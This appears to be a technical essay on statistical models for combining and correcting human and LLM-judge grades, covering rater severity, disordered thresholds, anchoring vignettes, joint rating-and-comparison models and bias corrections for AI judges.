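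Fit statistics also average over all the graders, so they can hide a mismatch that affects only some of them. They don't reveal shifts that all graders share, either. Twitter comments scored lower than YouTube and Reddit comments, especially at the hateful end. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that Twitter may have filtered out hateful comments, that their sampling may have missed some, or that graders may have read the language of tweets differently. Only the last would be a failure of invariance, and we can't tell from the ratings alone whether it happened.

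### Graders and the groups they belong to

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, tested whether graders' severity depends on whom a comment targets. They used three methods with different data requirements.

The simplest way to check whether graders mean the same thing by the same rating is to fit the model separately to ratings of different kinds of output and compare each grader's severity. One study fitted it to 19,686 ratings of comments about Black people and again to 7,333 ratings of comments about white people, keeping the question difficulties fixed so that both fits used the same scale. This gave two severities for each of 4,276 graders. The median Black grader was 0.35 units less severe with comments about Black people than with comments about white people, while the median white grader was 0.03 units more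 severe.

As odds ratios, these figures are 1.42 and 0.97. If a Black grader had an even chance of choosing "agree" over "disagree" for a comment about white people, the chance for an equally hateful comment about Black people would be about 59%. This shift is modest for one rating, but averaging over more graders from the same group would not remove it.

Another method keeps all the ratings in one model and adds an interaction between each grader and each target group. It gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two measures of a grader's leaning. It also includes a significance test for each grader, but most of the individual terms were not significant. Their lack of significance is weak evidence of invariance, because each grader rated only 26 comments and only some of those targeted the groups in question.

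The third method pools people by group, so it has much more data for each term. Sachdeva and colleagues used eight racial groups for both graders and targets, which gave 64 interaction terms. Graders in most groups were more likely to see hate in comments about their own group, and the effect was significant for white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern graders. Most interactions between different groups were small and not significant.

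It is hard to say whether these are shifts in thresholds or differences in what people are rating. Black graders found one comment that abused a Black woman more disrespectful, insulting, humiliating and hateful than white graders did, but the two groups agreed about how violent it was. A general shift in thresholds should have affected the violence ratings too, unless the comment was so far from a call for violence that a small shift made no difference.

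Correcting for the shift also means choosing a standard. Over 80% of the corpus's graders identified as white, so adjusting everyone to the average would mostly mean using white graders' thresholds. Sachdeva and colleagues avoid the word "bias" for this reason. They argue that people in a targeted group may recognise hostility that others miss, and that the majority may be the ones who need training. A developer could instead report a separate score for each group of graders, but would then no longer have a single score.

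### Nine LLM judges on the human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol used the corpus to compare nine LLM judges with human raters. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated only the LLM judges' severities and thresholds. The LLM judges' ratings therefore couldn't change the hatefulness scale.

All nine AI judges were less severe than the median human, meaning they more readily rated content as hateful. Their severities ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, so Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent ratings were about three times GPT-5.4's. In a larger set of 33 models, those that scored higher on a general capability index tended to be more severe, and so closer to human raters (r = 0.52).

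Subtracting each judge's severity would be enough if judges differed only in severity. Sachdeva and Boudol added an interaction for each of the 90 combinations of judge and question, and found 30 significant. We would expect about nine by chance at the 10% level, the loosest they mark. Every judge was more likely to answer yes to the overall hate speech question than its severity implied, while most were stricter than expected about dehumanisation, violence and genocide.

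Two comments illustrate these figures. In one, the writer swears at an immigrant and demands that they learn the language. About 65% of people called it dehumanising, but only 22% of the LLM judges did. The other describes violence against disabled people. Roughly 88% of both people and LLM judges called it violent, but 75% of people also called it genocidal, compared with 11% of the judges.

Sachdeva and Boudol conclude that the LLM judges read the severe questions more literally than people do. The genocide question, for example, is whether a comment calls for the deliberate killing of a large group, and the judges may be keeping closer to that wording. People's answers might reflect a halo effect, in which they rate a generally appalling comment high on every question. An LLM judge that differs from the human scale is therefore not always wrong.

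A judge who reads the genocide question literally and one who reads it loosely would both say yes to a comment that explicitly demands mass killing. They would differ only over comments that come close to that. Raising all of the literal judge's genocide ratings by the same amount would help with the close comments but distort the ratings of explicit ones. It would be better to rewrite the question so that everyone reads it the same way.

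The judges' ratings also depended on which group a comment targeted. With 5,990 comments and 14 target groups, 82 of 126 interactions between judge and target were significant. All nine LLM judges were more likely to see hate in comments about Muslims than the human scale predicted, and most were less likely to see it in comments about gay people. But the tests on human graders showed that the human scale isn't neutral here. If the graders in the corpus overlooked some hostility towards Muslims, an LLM judge that noticed it would appear biased.

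Even a judge's severity towards the same comments can change with the prompt. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, putting genocide first, most judges became more severe. The change was significant for the four judges with the lowest capability scores, whose odds of choosing the more hateful rating fell by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. Asking one question per prompt left most severities fairly stable, though MiniMax M2.5 moved from −0.40 to −1.03. A correction estimated with one prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

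Finally, they fitted a model to the LLM ratings alone, as a developer without human ratings would have to do. Its scores put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.916. The corpus probably raised the correlation, because Kennedy and colleagues had deliberately included many comments from both ends of the scale, which are easier to put in order.

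The distances between questions were less similar. The milder questions had about the same spacing on both scales, but dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the LLM scale. Two questions also changed rank, as dehumanisation became harder to endorse and the overall hate speech question became easier. A moderator who only wants the worst 100 comments could use either scale, but one who removes everything above a fixed score, or measures how much hatefulness has fallen, would get different results.

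### Disordered thresholds

The interactions above concern how strict a judge is, but a judge can also use the rating categories in a way the form's designer didn't intend. A Rasch model can reveal this because it allows the estimated thresholds between categories to be out of order.

On a form with the categories "disagree", "neutral" and "agree", thresholds of −1 and 1 make "neutral" the most likely rating for a comment with a score of 0, at 58%. If the thresholds are 1 and −1 instead, "neutral" has a probability of only 16% at that score, and the other two have 42% each. The probability of "neutral" is even lower at every other score, so as comments become more hateful, the most likely rating goes straight from "disagree" to "agree".

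Sachdeva and Boudol found one step out of order for insult and one for status, in addition to the disorder already described in the LLM ratings of dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Questions such as those on sentiment and respect worked well.

The nine judges still agreed with one another more than the human graders did on nine of the ten questions, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha on the reference comments. For violence, alpha was 0.758 for the judges and 0.697 for the humans. But agreement only requires the judges to give the same rating to the same comment. If all nine chose "strongly agree" for comments that call for violence and "strongly disagree" for the rest, alpha would be 1, its maximum, even though no judge had used the three middle categories.

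Measuring the judges' agreement with people doesn't reveal the problem either. Their average agreement with the median human rating was 0.872 on violence, measured by a weighted kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. People also have trouble with the middle categories, so Kennedy and colleagues had merged the five categories into two for violence, genocide, dehumanisation and status.

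Merging categories is usually the right repair, because whether a text calls for genocide is close to a yes/no question. But if some graders do use the middle categories consistently, merging discards their distinctions too. Disorder can also arise because a category is rare, so it helps to check how often graders chose each category before deciding that they misunderstood it.

### Two panels, the same summaries

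The hate speech judges ranked comments in nearly the same order as people did. Agreement was weaker in the news summary ratings that Cong and colleagues analysed, where the latent quality scores from eight people and those from 17 LLM judges had a correlation of only 0.37.

Random error explains little of the low correlation. The standard correction for it divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two panels' reliabilities, which raises the correlation only to 0.41.

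Cong and colleagues repeated the comparison with different panels. Ranking the summaries by each panel gives the following Spearman correlations. The larger judges are the seven with at least 7 billion parameters.

| Human graders | LLM judges | Correlation of quality | Correlation of hardness |
|---|---|---|---|
| all eight | all 17 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| all eight | seven larger | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| three experts | seven larger | 0.69 | 0.09 |

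The big improvement came from dropping the five crowdworkers, while dropping the small LLM judges barely helped. This suggests that experts and crowdworkers disagreed about what makes a good summary. A developer who tests an LLM judge against human ratings could therefore get a very different result depending on who gave the ratings.

The last column concerns which cases the panels found hard. Cong and colleagues define residual hardness as the average absolute gap between the ratings a summary received on one question and the ratings the model predicted. If the model predicts that three graders will give a summary 3.8, 3.2 and 4.1 for coherence, and they give it 5, 3 and 2, the gaps are 1.2, 0.2 and 2.1, and the hardness is 1.17. A bad summary has a hardness near 0 if every grader rates it about as low as the model predicts.

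How hard a case was for people was only weakly related to how hard it was for the LLM judges, even for the panels that agreed well about quality. Cong and colleagues called a case hard for a panel if its hardness was above that panel's median. With all the graders included, about 53% of the cases that were hard for the LLM judges were also hard for the people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Which group found more cases hard depended on the question. On consistency, which asks whether the article supports the summary's claims, 75% of the cases were hard for the LLM judges and 51% for the people. On coherence, 35% were hard for the LLM judges and 57% for the people.

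A plausible explanation is that checking facts against an article is hard for a small language model, while people have more varied ideas of what makes a text coherent. The largest judge had only 14 billion parameters, so the consistency result may not apply to the strongest current models.

Residual hardness is a rough measure. It averages the gaps of three to 17 graders, so noise alone would pull the correlations towards 0. It can reflect a badly fitting model as well as a hard case. Cong and colleagues checked whether the mismatch arose only because graders' severity varies by question. Adding an interaction between grader and question raised the correlation only to 0.12, so whatever separates the panels is more specific to individual summaries. Their model also forced the thresholds into order, so it couldn't have revealed disordered ones.

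A developer could use such results to decide which cases to send to people. A simple classifier using features such as length and wording could partly predict which cases were easy for people but hard for the LLM judges. Given one such case and one other, it would pick the right one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which is too weak to rely on for individual cases.

### Anchoring vignettes

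All the methods so far compare graders with one another, so they can't detect a shift that everyone shares. Detecting it requires something whose quality doesn't depend on the ratings. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) proposed a fixed reference of this kind for surveys in which people rate themselves. Respondents also rate a few fictional people, each described in a short passage called an anchoring vignette. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so differences in how people rate them reveal differences in how they use the scale.

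In *Anchoring Vignettes (II)*, Sebastian Bauhoff gives examples from a health survey that asks people how much difficulty they have moving around. One vignette describes Paul, who runs 20 km twice a week and plays soccer, and another describes Mary, who jogs 4 km twice a week. If one respondent says that Mary has no difficulty and another says she has some, the two would probably describe their own health differently even if it were identical.

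For AI outputs, the vignettes would be fixed example answers that every grader rates alongside the new ones. Suppose a lenient grader gives a weak example 3 stars and a strong example 5, while a strict grader gives them 1 and 3. A new answer gets 4 stars from the lenient grader and 3 from the strict one. The lenient grader places it between the two examples, while the strict grader places it level with the strong one, so the strict grader thinks more highly of it despite giving it fewer stars.

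The simpler of the two corrections that King and colleagues offer replaces each rating with its position relative to the examples. Two examples give five possible positions, from below the weak one to above the strong one. This correction doesn't assume normal curves, but it gives no clear position if a grader rates both examples the same. The other correction is a statistical model that estimates people's thresholds from their ratings of the examples. It makes the survey cheaper because not everyone has to rate every example.

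Both corrections rest on two assumptions. One is response consistency, which means that graders use the scale the same way for the vignettes as for whatever else they rate. A grader who recognises the vignettes as a test and takes more care over them would violate this assumption, as would an LLM judge that had seen the vignettes and their scores in its training data.

The other assumption, vignette equivalence, is that all graders perceive the same level of quality in a given vignette, apart from random error. This fails if graders want different things. If the strong vignette is long and the weak one short, graders who like short answers may rank the weak one higher, and comparing new answers with these vignettes would make no sense. A reversal like this makes the failure visible, but it is harder to notice when all graders rank the vignettes in the same order and some see a much bigger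 gap between them.

Writing good examples is difficult too. Kennedy and colleagues chose the reference comments in the hate speech corpus to represent a series of levels, from supportive speech to calls for genocide. These comments resemble vignettes, although the researchers estimated the comments' scores from the ratings instead of fixing them in advance. The average score rose from level to level as planned, but violence and genocide had similar averages, as did hostility and dehumanisation, and some comments seemed to belong in a neighbouring level.

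Questions with known answers give a latent scale a firmer anchor. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) had LLM judges rate answers from 1 to 5 and used answers known to be right or wrong to fix the two ends of its scale. Judges who weren't shown the correct answer gave right answers an average of 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32. When they were shown it, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, so the gap grew from 1.59 points to 3.30.

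The study defined the scale using the second set of ratings, which judges made with the answer key, but had them rate the experimental answers without it. This makes the anchors clearer but puts response consistency at risk, because the judges knew more about the anchors than about the other answers. On a linear scale between the anchors, a right answer rated without the key would score only 70% of the way from wrong to right. That score may fairly measure how convincing the answer looks to a judge, but it would understate how often such answers are correct.

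Another approach is to show the judge an example answer with a score before it rates anything. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) tests this to see whether it makes the judge's ratings more consistent across queries. Unlike a vignette, the example changes from query to query, and its score comes from an LLM judge. If that judge is too lenient, the example will make the new ratings more lenient too.

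Correctness is only part of what people usually mean by quality. A developer can plant a factual error in an otherwise identical answer and know which version is more accurate, but there is no answer key for warmth or tone. For these qualities, vignette equivalence depends on the graders already sharing an idea of, for example, what a warm answer is.

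## Whether stars, sliders, comparisons and categories can share one scale

Stars from one round of testing, slider scores from an LLM judge and comparisons from users can share one scale under two conditions. Some outputs or chatbots must have grades in more than one format, and graders must judge the same thing when they compare answers as when they rate them. Unordered categories also need ordered grades alongside them, or an order that the analyst assumes.

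### One quality behind every grade

The joint model gives each output a single quality, θ, and works out how probable each kind of grade is at that quality. For stars it can use the graded response model. If F(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic curve, the chance of k stars or more is

F(α(θ − βₖ)),

with the grader's thresholds βₖ and discrimination α as before.

Sliders need a link function, which is a curve that turns a quality of any size into a score between the slider's two ends. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, use the logistic curve again for continuous scores. On a slider from 0 to 100, the average score is then

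100 × F(a + bθ),

where a and b describe how the grader uses the slider. If b is 1, raising an answer's quality by 0.5 moves its expected score from 72 to 81, but only from 95 to 97 near the top, so the prediction never runs off the end. The curve gives only the average. To combine sliders with other formats, the analyst must also assume how scores scatter around it.

For comparisons, the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the chance that a grader prefers A to B is

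F(θ_A − θ_B).

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a similar model in 1927. It assumes that the grader's impression of each answer is its true quality plus an independent normal error of variance 1, and that the grader picks the answer that seems better. The difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of √2, so the chance of preferring A is Φ((θ_A − θ_B)/√2). When A is better by one unit, this chance is 73% under Bradley–Terry and 76% under Thurstone's model.

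The Bradley–Terry formula also follows from the Rasch model. Suppose a grader marks A and B pass or fail, with the same threshold τ for both, and exactly one of them passes. The odds that it was A are exp(θ_A − τ) to exp(θ_B − τ). The threshold cancels, so the probability that it was A is F(θ_A − θ_B). Under a Rasch model, a comparison therefore carries the same information as a pair of pass/fail marks that differ.

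The analyst then fits all the grades together by maximum likelihood, with a term for each format and the same θs in every term.

### Which outputs need both formats

Suppose several graders give stars to answers A and B, and the model places A at 1.2 and B at 0.2. Nobody gives stars to a third answer, C, but 100 graders compare it with B, and 73 prefer C. The log-odds of 73 to 27 are about 1, so the model places C one unit above B, at 1.2. That is level with A, although no grader has compared A and C.

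This works only because B has grades in both formats. If graders had given stars to A alone, the comparisons would still put C one unit above B, but they wouldn't show where the pair belongs on the scale. If an answer needs a quality of at least 0 to be usable, B and C could both be unusable, at −3 and −2, or both usable, at 2 and 3, and graders would prefer C 73% of the time in either case. More comparisons of B and C would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't show whether either answer is usable.

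One shared answer is enough only if a unit of quality has the same effect in both formats. Graders may notice smaller differences when two answers are side by side. The comparison term should then be F(c(θ_A − θ_B)), with c above 1. To estimate c, the analyst needs comparisons between answers whose difference in quality is known from their star ratings. If 88 of 100 graders prefer A to B, the log-odds are 2, but the difference in quality estimated from the stars is only 1, so c is 2. C is then only half a unit above B, at 0.7, and no longer level with A. Sliders likewise need at least two shared answers of different quality, because a and b are both unknown.

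A comparison form can supply the missing zero by offering an option such as "both are bad". In the threshold model, a rater picks this option when both impressions fall below some minimum. LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where users compare anonymous chatbots, lets them mark a tie as good or bad.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tested anchoring on 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three genres. The experts rated every painting from 1 to 5 on five criteria and also made 45,900 comparisons. The researchers used the paintings with the closest agreement between experts' ratings as anchors, and pulled the comparison-based scores towards the anchors' average ratings. They did this with both Elo (the rating system used in chess) and a version of Bradley–Terry that allows ties.

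The two methods' scores differed by an average of 0.157 points on the five-point scale with anchors, compared with 0.282 without them. Some of this improvement was inevitable because both methods used the same anchors and the same final conversion to five points. The closer agreement shows that anchors determine the scale, but it doesn't show that the resulting scale is correct.

### Testing a joint model of chatbots

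Katoch and colleagues apply the joint model to chatbots instead of single outputs, so θ is a chatbot's ability and the overlap comes from chatbots that have both ratings and comparisons. Their ratings follow a many-facet Rasch model. For comparisons, they extend Bradley–Terry to

F(θ_A − θ_B + γ + λ_A − λ_B),

where γ is the advantage of being shown first and λ is the judge's affinity for a chatbot, such as one from its own provider. They also add terms for the length of the answers and for each judge's own position bias.

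They fitted the model to MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, using pairwise comparisons and single scores that they say were judged by GPT-4. The last column below gives each estimate as the chance of beating an equally good answer.

| Effect | Estimate | Printed 95% interval | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being shown first | −0.165 | −0.253 to +0.076 | 46% |
| Being one standard deviation longer | +0.163 | +0.058 to +0.268 | 54% |
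| Coming from the judge's own provider | +0.411 | none | 60% |

The printed interval for position probably contains a misprint. The estimate is 0.088 above the lower end and 0.241 below the upper end, whereas the interval for length is symmetric. Changing the upper end from +0.076 to −0.076 would centre the interval almost exactly on the estimate. The printed interval includes 0, so only the corrected one supports the paper's conclusion that the judge favours the second answer.

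The effect of the judge's own provider is harder to accept. If GPT-4 favours OpenAI's chatbots, correcting for this should lower their scores. But according to the paper, chatbots affiliated with the provider received the largest upward corrections, and the others moved down. The sign of the affinity term may be wrong somewhere, or other changes may have outweighed its effect, because the corrected model adds ratings, length and position to the plain Bradley–Terry model at once.

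If GPT-4 was the only judge, its affinity for OpenAI chatbots would be hard to separate from their ability, because every grade of an OpenAI chatbot would include both. Adding 0.4 to the affinity and subtracting 0.4 from the ability of every OpenAI chatbot would leave the predicted grades exactly the same. Only the ridge penalty, which pulls estimates towards zero, would determine which version the model produced. Separating favouritism from ability requires human judges or judges from other providers. Katoch and colleagues do report that position bias varied across judges, with a standard deviation of 0.337, which would be impossible to estimate from one judge, but they don't explain who the other judges were.

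Position bias is easier to separate, because the analyst can show the same pair in both orders. *BayesJudge* (2026), a model for comparisons by people and LLMs, codes the two orders as +1 and −1 and gives each LLM judge its own bias term. In a simple version without ties, if a judge prefers A 80% of the time when A comes first and 60% when A comes second, the log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41. Their average, 0.90, measures A's lead over B, and half their difference, 0.49, measures the bias.

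The corrected and uncorrected MT-Bench rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.80. If there were no ties, this means 90% of the pairs of chatbots were in the same order in both rankings. The correlation doesn't show which ranking is right.

Katoch and colleagues simulated 30 chatbots, so the right answer was known. They tested six comparison schedules, with ratings making up 10%, 50% or 90% of the data, and averaged 50 trials for each combination. The joint model beat win rates and average scores in almost all settings. Its lead was largest under uneven schedules, such as Swiss tournaments, which pair players with similar records.

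Win rates and average scores are weak baselines, however. A win rate ignores how strong the opponents were, so it underrates a good chatbot that was compared mostly with other good ones. The plain Bradley–Terry model already corrects for that. Each baseline also used only part of the data, because a win rate can't include ratings and an average score can't include comparisons. We can't tell from these results how much of the improvement came from correcting judges' biases and how much came from combining the two formats.

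### Why the formats need a weight

Katoch and colleagues combine the two kinds of data with a weight, ω:

(likelihood of comparisons)^ω × (likelihood of ratings)^(1 − ω).

They set ω to 0.5, which makes both exponents 0.5. The formula is then the square root of the ordinary joint likelihood and has its maximum in the same place, so the weight doesn't equalize the influence of the two formats. If there are 10,000 comparisons and 500 ratings, the comparisons will dominate just as they would with no weight. The only difference in the estimates comes from the ridge penalty, which counts twice as much because the log-likelihood is half as large.

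The joint model needs no weight if it is correct and the grades are independent, because more informative grades already have more influence. A weight is useful when these conditions fail. For example, a thousand comparisons from repeated calls to one LLM judge may contain much less information than a thousand independent comparisons. A developer may also trust one format more than another. Setting ω to 0.8 makes each comparison count four times as much, relative to a rating, as it would in the ordinary likelihood.

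A sensible way to choose ω is to try several values and see which best predicts held-out human grades. Katoch and colleagues acknowledge that the choice matters but give no rule for making it. Weighting the data by ω also makes the usual standard errors invalid. Ignoring the penalty, intervals calculated directly from the halved log-likelihood would be about 41% too wide even at ω = 0.5.

A weight can't correct a difference in units either. Katoch and colleagues' formulas assume that one unit of ability changes the log-odds equally in a comparison and between adjacent ratings. If graders are twice as sensitive to ability in comparisons, changing ω will change how much each format influences the estimates, but the model still needs a separate parameter like c to account for the difference in sensitivity.

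### Tying automatic grades to human ones

When most of the grades come from LLM judges, the shared scale may describe what the judges like. Maia Polo and colleagues address this with a model called Bridge, which puts a latent human score, Zʰ, behind both kinds of grade. The LLM judge's score is

Zˡ = βZʰ + γX,

where X contains features such as length or bold text, and γ measures how much more or less the judge responds to them than people do. Ratings come from cutting these scores at thresholds. For comparisons, the score describes B's advantage over A, and the ordered categories are "A wins", "tie" and "B wins".

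Because Zʰ is unobserved, fitting starts by computing Zˡ from the LLM judge's probabilities for each possible rating, then finds the β, γ and human thresholds that best predict a set of human grades. Suppose a judge gives an answer a 90% chance of a pass. The log-odds are 2.2, so with a threshold of 0, Zˡ is 2.2. If β is 2 and there are no other features, Zʰ is 1.1. With a human threshold of 0, the model then corrects for the judge's overconfidence by putting the chance that a person passes the answer at 75%.

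Maia Polo and colleagues tested six LLM judges on 2,780 rated answers from BigGen Bench, a benchmark with five-level rubrics, and 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. They fitted the correction with 20 to 320 human grades. Even without the extra features, the correction improved the judges' average accuracy and calibration on both datasets. Bridge shows that one kind of model suits both ratings and comparisons, but each format was fitted separately, on different answers, so these experiments don't put the two on a common scale.

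The results also complicate Katoch and colleagues' correction for length. All six judges favoured short answers more than people did, and so did GPT-4 Turbo in a further test. This is consistent with GPT-4's preference for long answers on MT-Bench, because people may prefer them even more strongly. If so, subtracting the judge's whole preference for length could move its scores further from human opinion. Whether to subtract it depends on whether the developer wants to predict human preferences or thinks people also overvalue length.

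*Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2026) combines the formats. Its model gives each chatbot a score on each of ten skills, each prompt a weight for how much it demands each skill, and each grader a weight for how much each skill affects their grades. It multiplies the three numbers for each skill and adds the results to get the chatbot's capability on that prompt, as that grader sees it. A rating depends on where this capability falls among a set of thresholds, and a comparison depends on the difference between two chatbots' capabilities.

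The model is first fitted to plentiful LLM grades, which determine the skills and demands. It is then fitted to a small number of human grades, which determine how people weigh the skills and where they put their thresholds. On LMArena, the LLM grades came from 24 versions of an LLM judge with different instructions. Half rated single answers and half compared pairs. The human grades were nearly 5,000 comparisons among ten chatbots. Two other tests used BigGen Bench and Gecko, a benchmark for image generators.

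On all three benchmarks, the model predicted human grades better than models that used human grades alone. With 10% of the human grades, it could distinguish some systems within narrow categories of prompt. On Gecko, for example, it rated Google's Imagen significantly worse than some rivals on prompts involving counts of several objects, but couldn't distinguish it from the generator SDXL on prompts that combined objects and attributes. It also closely predicted the average human score or win rate of systems with no human grades in its training data.

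In simulations with 20 LLM judges that shared a bias, the model recovered human preferences well as long as the judges also differed from one another. This held even when the judges' preferences were opposed to people's, because the second stage could reverse the sign. In the worst case, where the judges were nearly identical and their preferences had little to do with people's, the error roughly doubled. Twenty prompts for the same LLM could easily produce such a panel.

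When people only compare answers, however, the scale still has no zero. The LLM judges' ratings can't supply one, because people may set a different standard for each prompt. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore warn against comparing a chatbot's human scores across prompts when the human grades are comparisons. LMArena's users did mark some ties as bad, but both this study and Bridge merged them with the good ones.

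### Whether comparing and rating elicit the same judgement

All these models assume that a grader relies on the same impression of an answer when giving stars as when stating a preference. The best check is to collect both on the same answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) did this for a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia. Annotators rated two answers to each prompt from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and other qualities, then compared them on a six-step scale from the first being much better to the second being much better.

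The average preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. This is consistent with a shared scale, because comparisons can reveal differences too small to show up in star ratings.

The 0.90 probably overstates how well the formats agree. The same people gave both judgements in one sitting, so they could make their preferences match the ratings they had just given. Wang and colleagues also calculated the figure after averaging the three most similar preferences for each pair and discarding the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart. Before this cleaning, agreement between individual annotators was only moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.489. The researchers also excluded the answer "neither response is valid", the only option on the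 form that could have shown that both responses were bad.

Under the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later dataset in the series, annotators should match the strength of a preference to the difference in helpfulness, and give both answers a helpfulness of 2 or less if neither is valid. These rules make the formats easier to combine, but a high correlation between the formats is then partly evidence that annotators followed instructions.

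Ratings and comparisons agree much less often when annotators work on the two formats independently. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 and separate comparisons of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot. The order implied by the ratings disagreed with the comparison in 58% of cases for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5.

That figure counts a tie in one format and a preference in the other as a disagreement, even though a threshold model would often predict that combination. About 80% of the ratings were above 4, so ties must have been common. People also disagreed with one another about the comparisons, with one person's choice matching the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called a tie. The disagreeing pairs tended to be close in quality, as we would expect from noise and rounding.

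Some of the disagreement seems to come from the format. Bansal and colleagues found that annotators tended to give denser answers higher ratings but to choose the more accurate answer in comparisons. If that pattern is general, ratings and comparisons weight aspects of quality differently, and no threshold or unit can reconcile them. The format also affected which system looked better. When people compared answers, a system tuned with comparisons led the original chatbot by 11.2 percentage points and one tuned with ratings led by 5.3. When people rated the answers, the leads were 4 and 5 points, respectively.

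The paintings allow a cleaner test of consistency, because the same experts judged the same works in both formats. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when derived from comparisons than from ratings, with Kendall's W at 0.795 and 0.697 respectively (1 is perfect agreement). Each expert compared a painting about 24 times on each criterion but rated it only once, which would favour comparisons. However, Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgements. Comparisons may therefore be better for ordering works of similar quality, but agreement among experts can't show that the two formats measure the same thing.

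The formats may be nearly interchangeable for training. Wang and colleagues trained reward models, which score answers during a chatbot's training, on each kind of data. On a benchmark of 2,985 tasks, the best model trained only on helpfulness ratings got 93.0% right, and the best trained only on preferences got 92.7%. Training the first model further on preferences raised its score to 93.7%. Each figure has a standard error of about half a point, so even this gain could be chance.

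A developer who plans to merge formats can cheaply check whether they share one scale by having some graders rate a set of answers and others compare the same answers. Ties in the ratings don't count against a shared scale. If the comparisons repeatedly reverse clear differences in the ratings, for example by favouring accurate answers where the ratings favoured detailed ones, the developer should keep two scores or choose the format closer to how people will use the system.

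### Categories with no order

Labels such as "refused" and "invented a source" have no known order, so they can't be divided by thresholds along a line, as a polychoric correlation requires. Harshvardhan and Ranjan recommend measures of association such as Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for unrelated labels to 1 for perfectly related ones. V has no sign, so it can show that error types are related to star ratings but not which errors go with low ones. They warn that a V of 0.5 and a polychoric correlation of 0.5 mean different things, so an analyst shouldn't mix them in a matrix and calculate loadings from it.

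The nominal response model, which R. Darrell Bock published in 1972, can connect such labels to quality. It gives each category c a slope a꜀ and an intercept b꜀. The chance of category c is

exp(a꜀θ + b꜀) / (the sum of the same expression over all categories).

Suppose "no fault", "refused" and "invented a source" have slopes of 1, 0 and −1, and all the intercepts are 0. An answer with a quality of 1 then gets these labels with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and an answer with a quality of −1 gets them with probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. An invented source is therefore strong evidence of low quality, while a refusal is weak evidence either way because it is about equally likely for both answers. The slopes put the labels in order, even though the labels have no order of their own. If we fix the slopes at 0, 1, 2 and so on, we get the Rasch model for ordered ratings, so we can also use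 Bock's model to test whether categories that a designer thought were ordered really are.

If the same AI outputs also have star ratings, the model can use them to estimate the categories' slopes, learning for example that invented sources go with low ratings. With only unordered categories, even across several questions, it could learn which labels tend to occur together but not which end of the scale is good, because reversing the sign of θ and of every slope would fit equally well.

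A category order learned from star ratings also reflects the errors that star graders miss. If they don't check references, an invented source may make an answer look well researched and raise its star rating. The model would then give "invented a source" a high slope and count it as a sign of quality. A developer who knows that it is a fault would have to set the order in advance.

The right order of categories can also change with the prompt. Refusing is probably the best response to a request for help with a poisoning and among the worst responses to a request for a soup recipe. A model with one slope for both would average the two cases, and its estimate might show no relationship between refusals and quality. The model needs a separate slope for each type of prompt, or the rating form needs separate labels for justified and unjustified refusals.

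Bock's model also assumes that, at a given quality, the ratio between the probabilities of two labels doesn't depend on which other labels the form offers. Suppose graders choose "refused" and "invented a source" equally often, and then "misquoted a source" is added to the form. We would expect the new label to take most of its share from "invented a source", which is a similar fault, but the model predicts that both existing labels lose the same proportion of their share. A multinomial probit avoids this assumption. It gives each label a hidden appeal with a normally distributed error, assumes the grader picks the label with the highest appeal, and lets the errors of similar labels be correlated. But with the 13 error types in *CulturalRiddles*, it could require estimating 77 variances and covariances, far too many for most projects.

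Maia Polo and colleagues extend Bridge to unordered categories by giving each label except a baseline its own latent score. This version predicted human ratings about as well as the ordered one, but 13 error types would produce 12 scores and no ranking of answers. *BayesJudge* uses confusion matrices, which also don't require ordered categories. Each human grader's matrix gives the chance that they report "A", "B" or "tie" for each possible underlying verdict. If each grader confuses error types at the same rates for every item, the same approach could estimate the most probable error type, but not how bad each error is.

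Often the simplest method is to ask graders to rank the error types from least to most harmful for each kind of prompt. The developer can then treat the labels as ordinal ratings. The order is still an assumption, but other people can see it and dispute it.

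## Whether the corrected scores rank systems better

Developers mostly combine grades to choose between systems. For that purpose, a latent-variable model is worth its extra complexity only if it puts systems in the right order more often than plain averages do. It has the best chance of doing so when some systems get stricter graders than others.

Suppose system A's answers deserve 4.0 stars on average and system B's deserve 3.8. One grader scores accurately, and another scores every answer one star too low. The strict grader rates 80% of A's answers but only 20% of B's, and the accurate grader rates the rest. A's raw average is then 4.0 − 0.8, or 3.2, and B's is 3.8 − 0.2, or 3.6, so the worse system appears to lead by 0.4 stars.

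The error in the gap between the systems' averages equals the difference in the graders' severity (1 star) times the difference between the shares of each system's answers that the strict grader rated (0.6), which gives 0.6 stars. If the strict grader had rated half of each system's answers, both averages would have fallen by 0.5 stars and the order would have been right. Random assignment comes close to this even split. If a coin toss decided who rated each answer, with 50 answers per system, the error would typically be about 0.1 stars.

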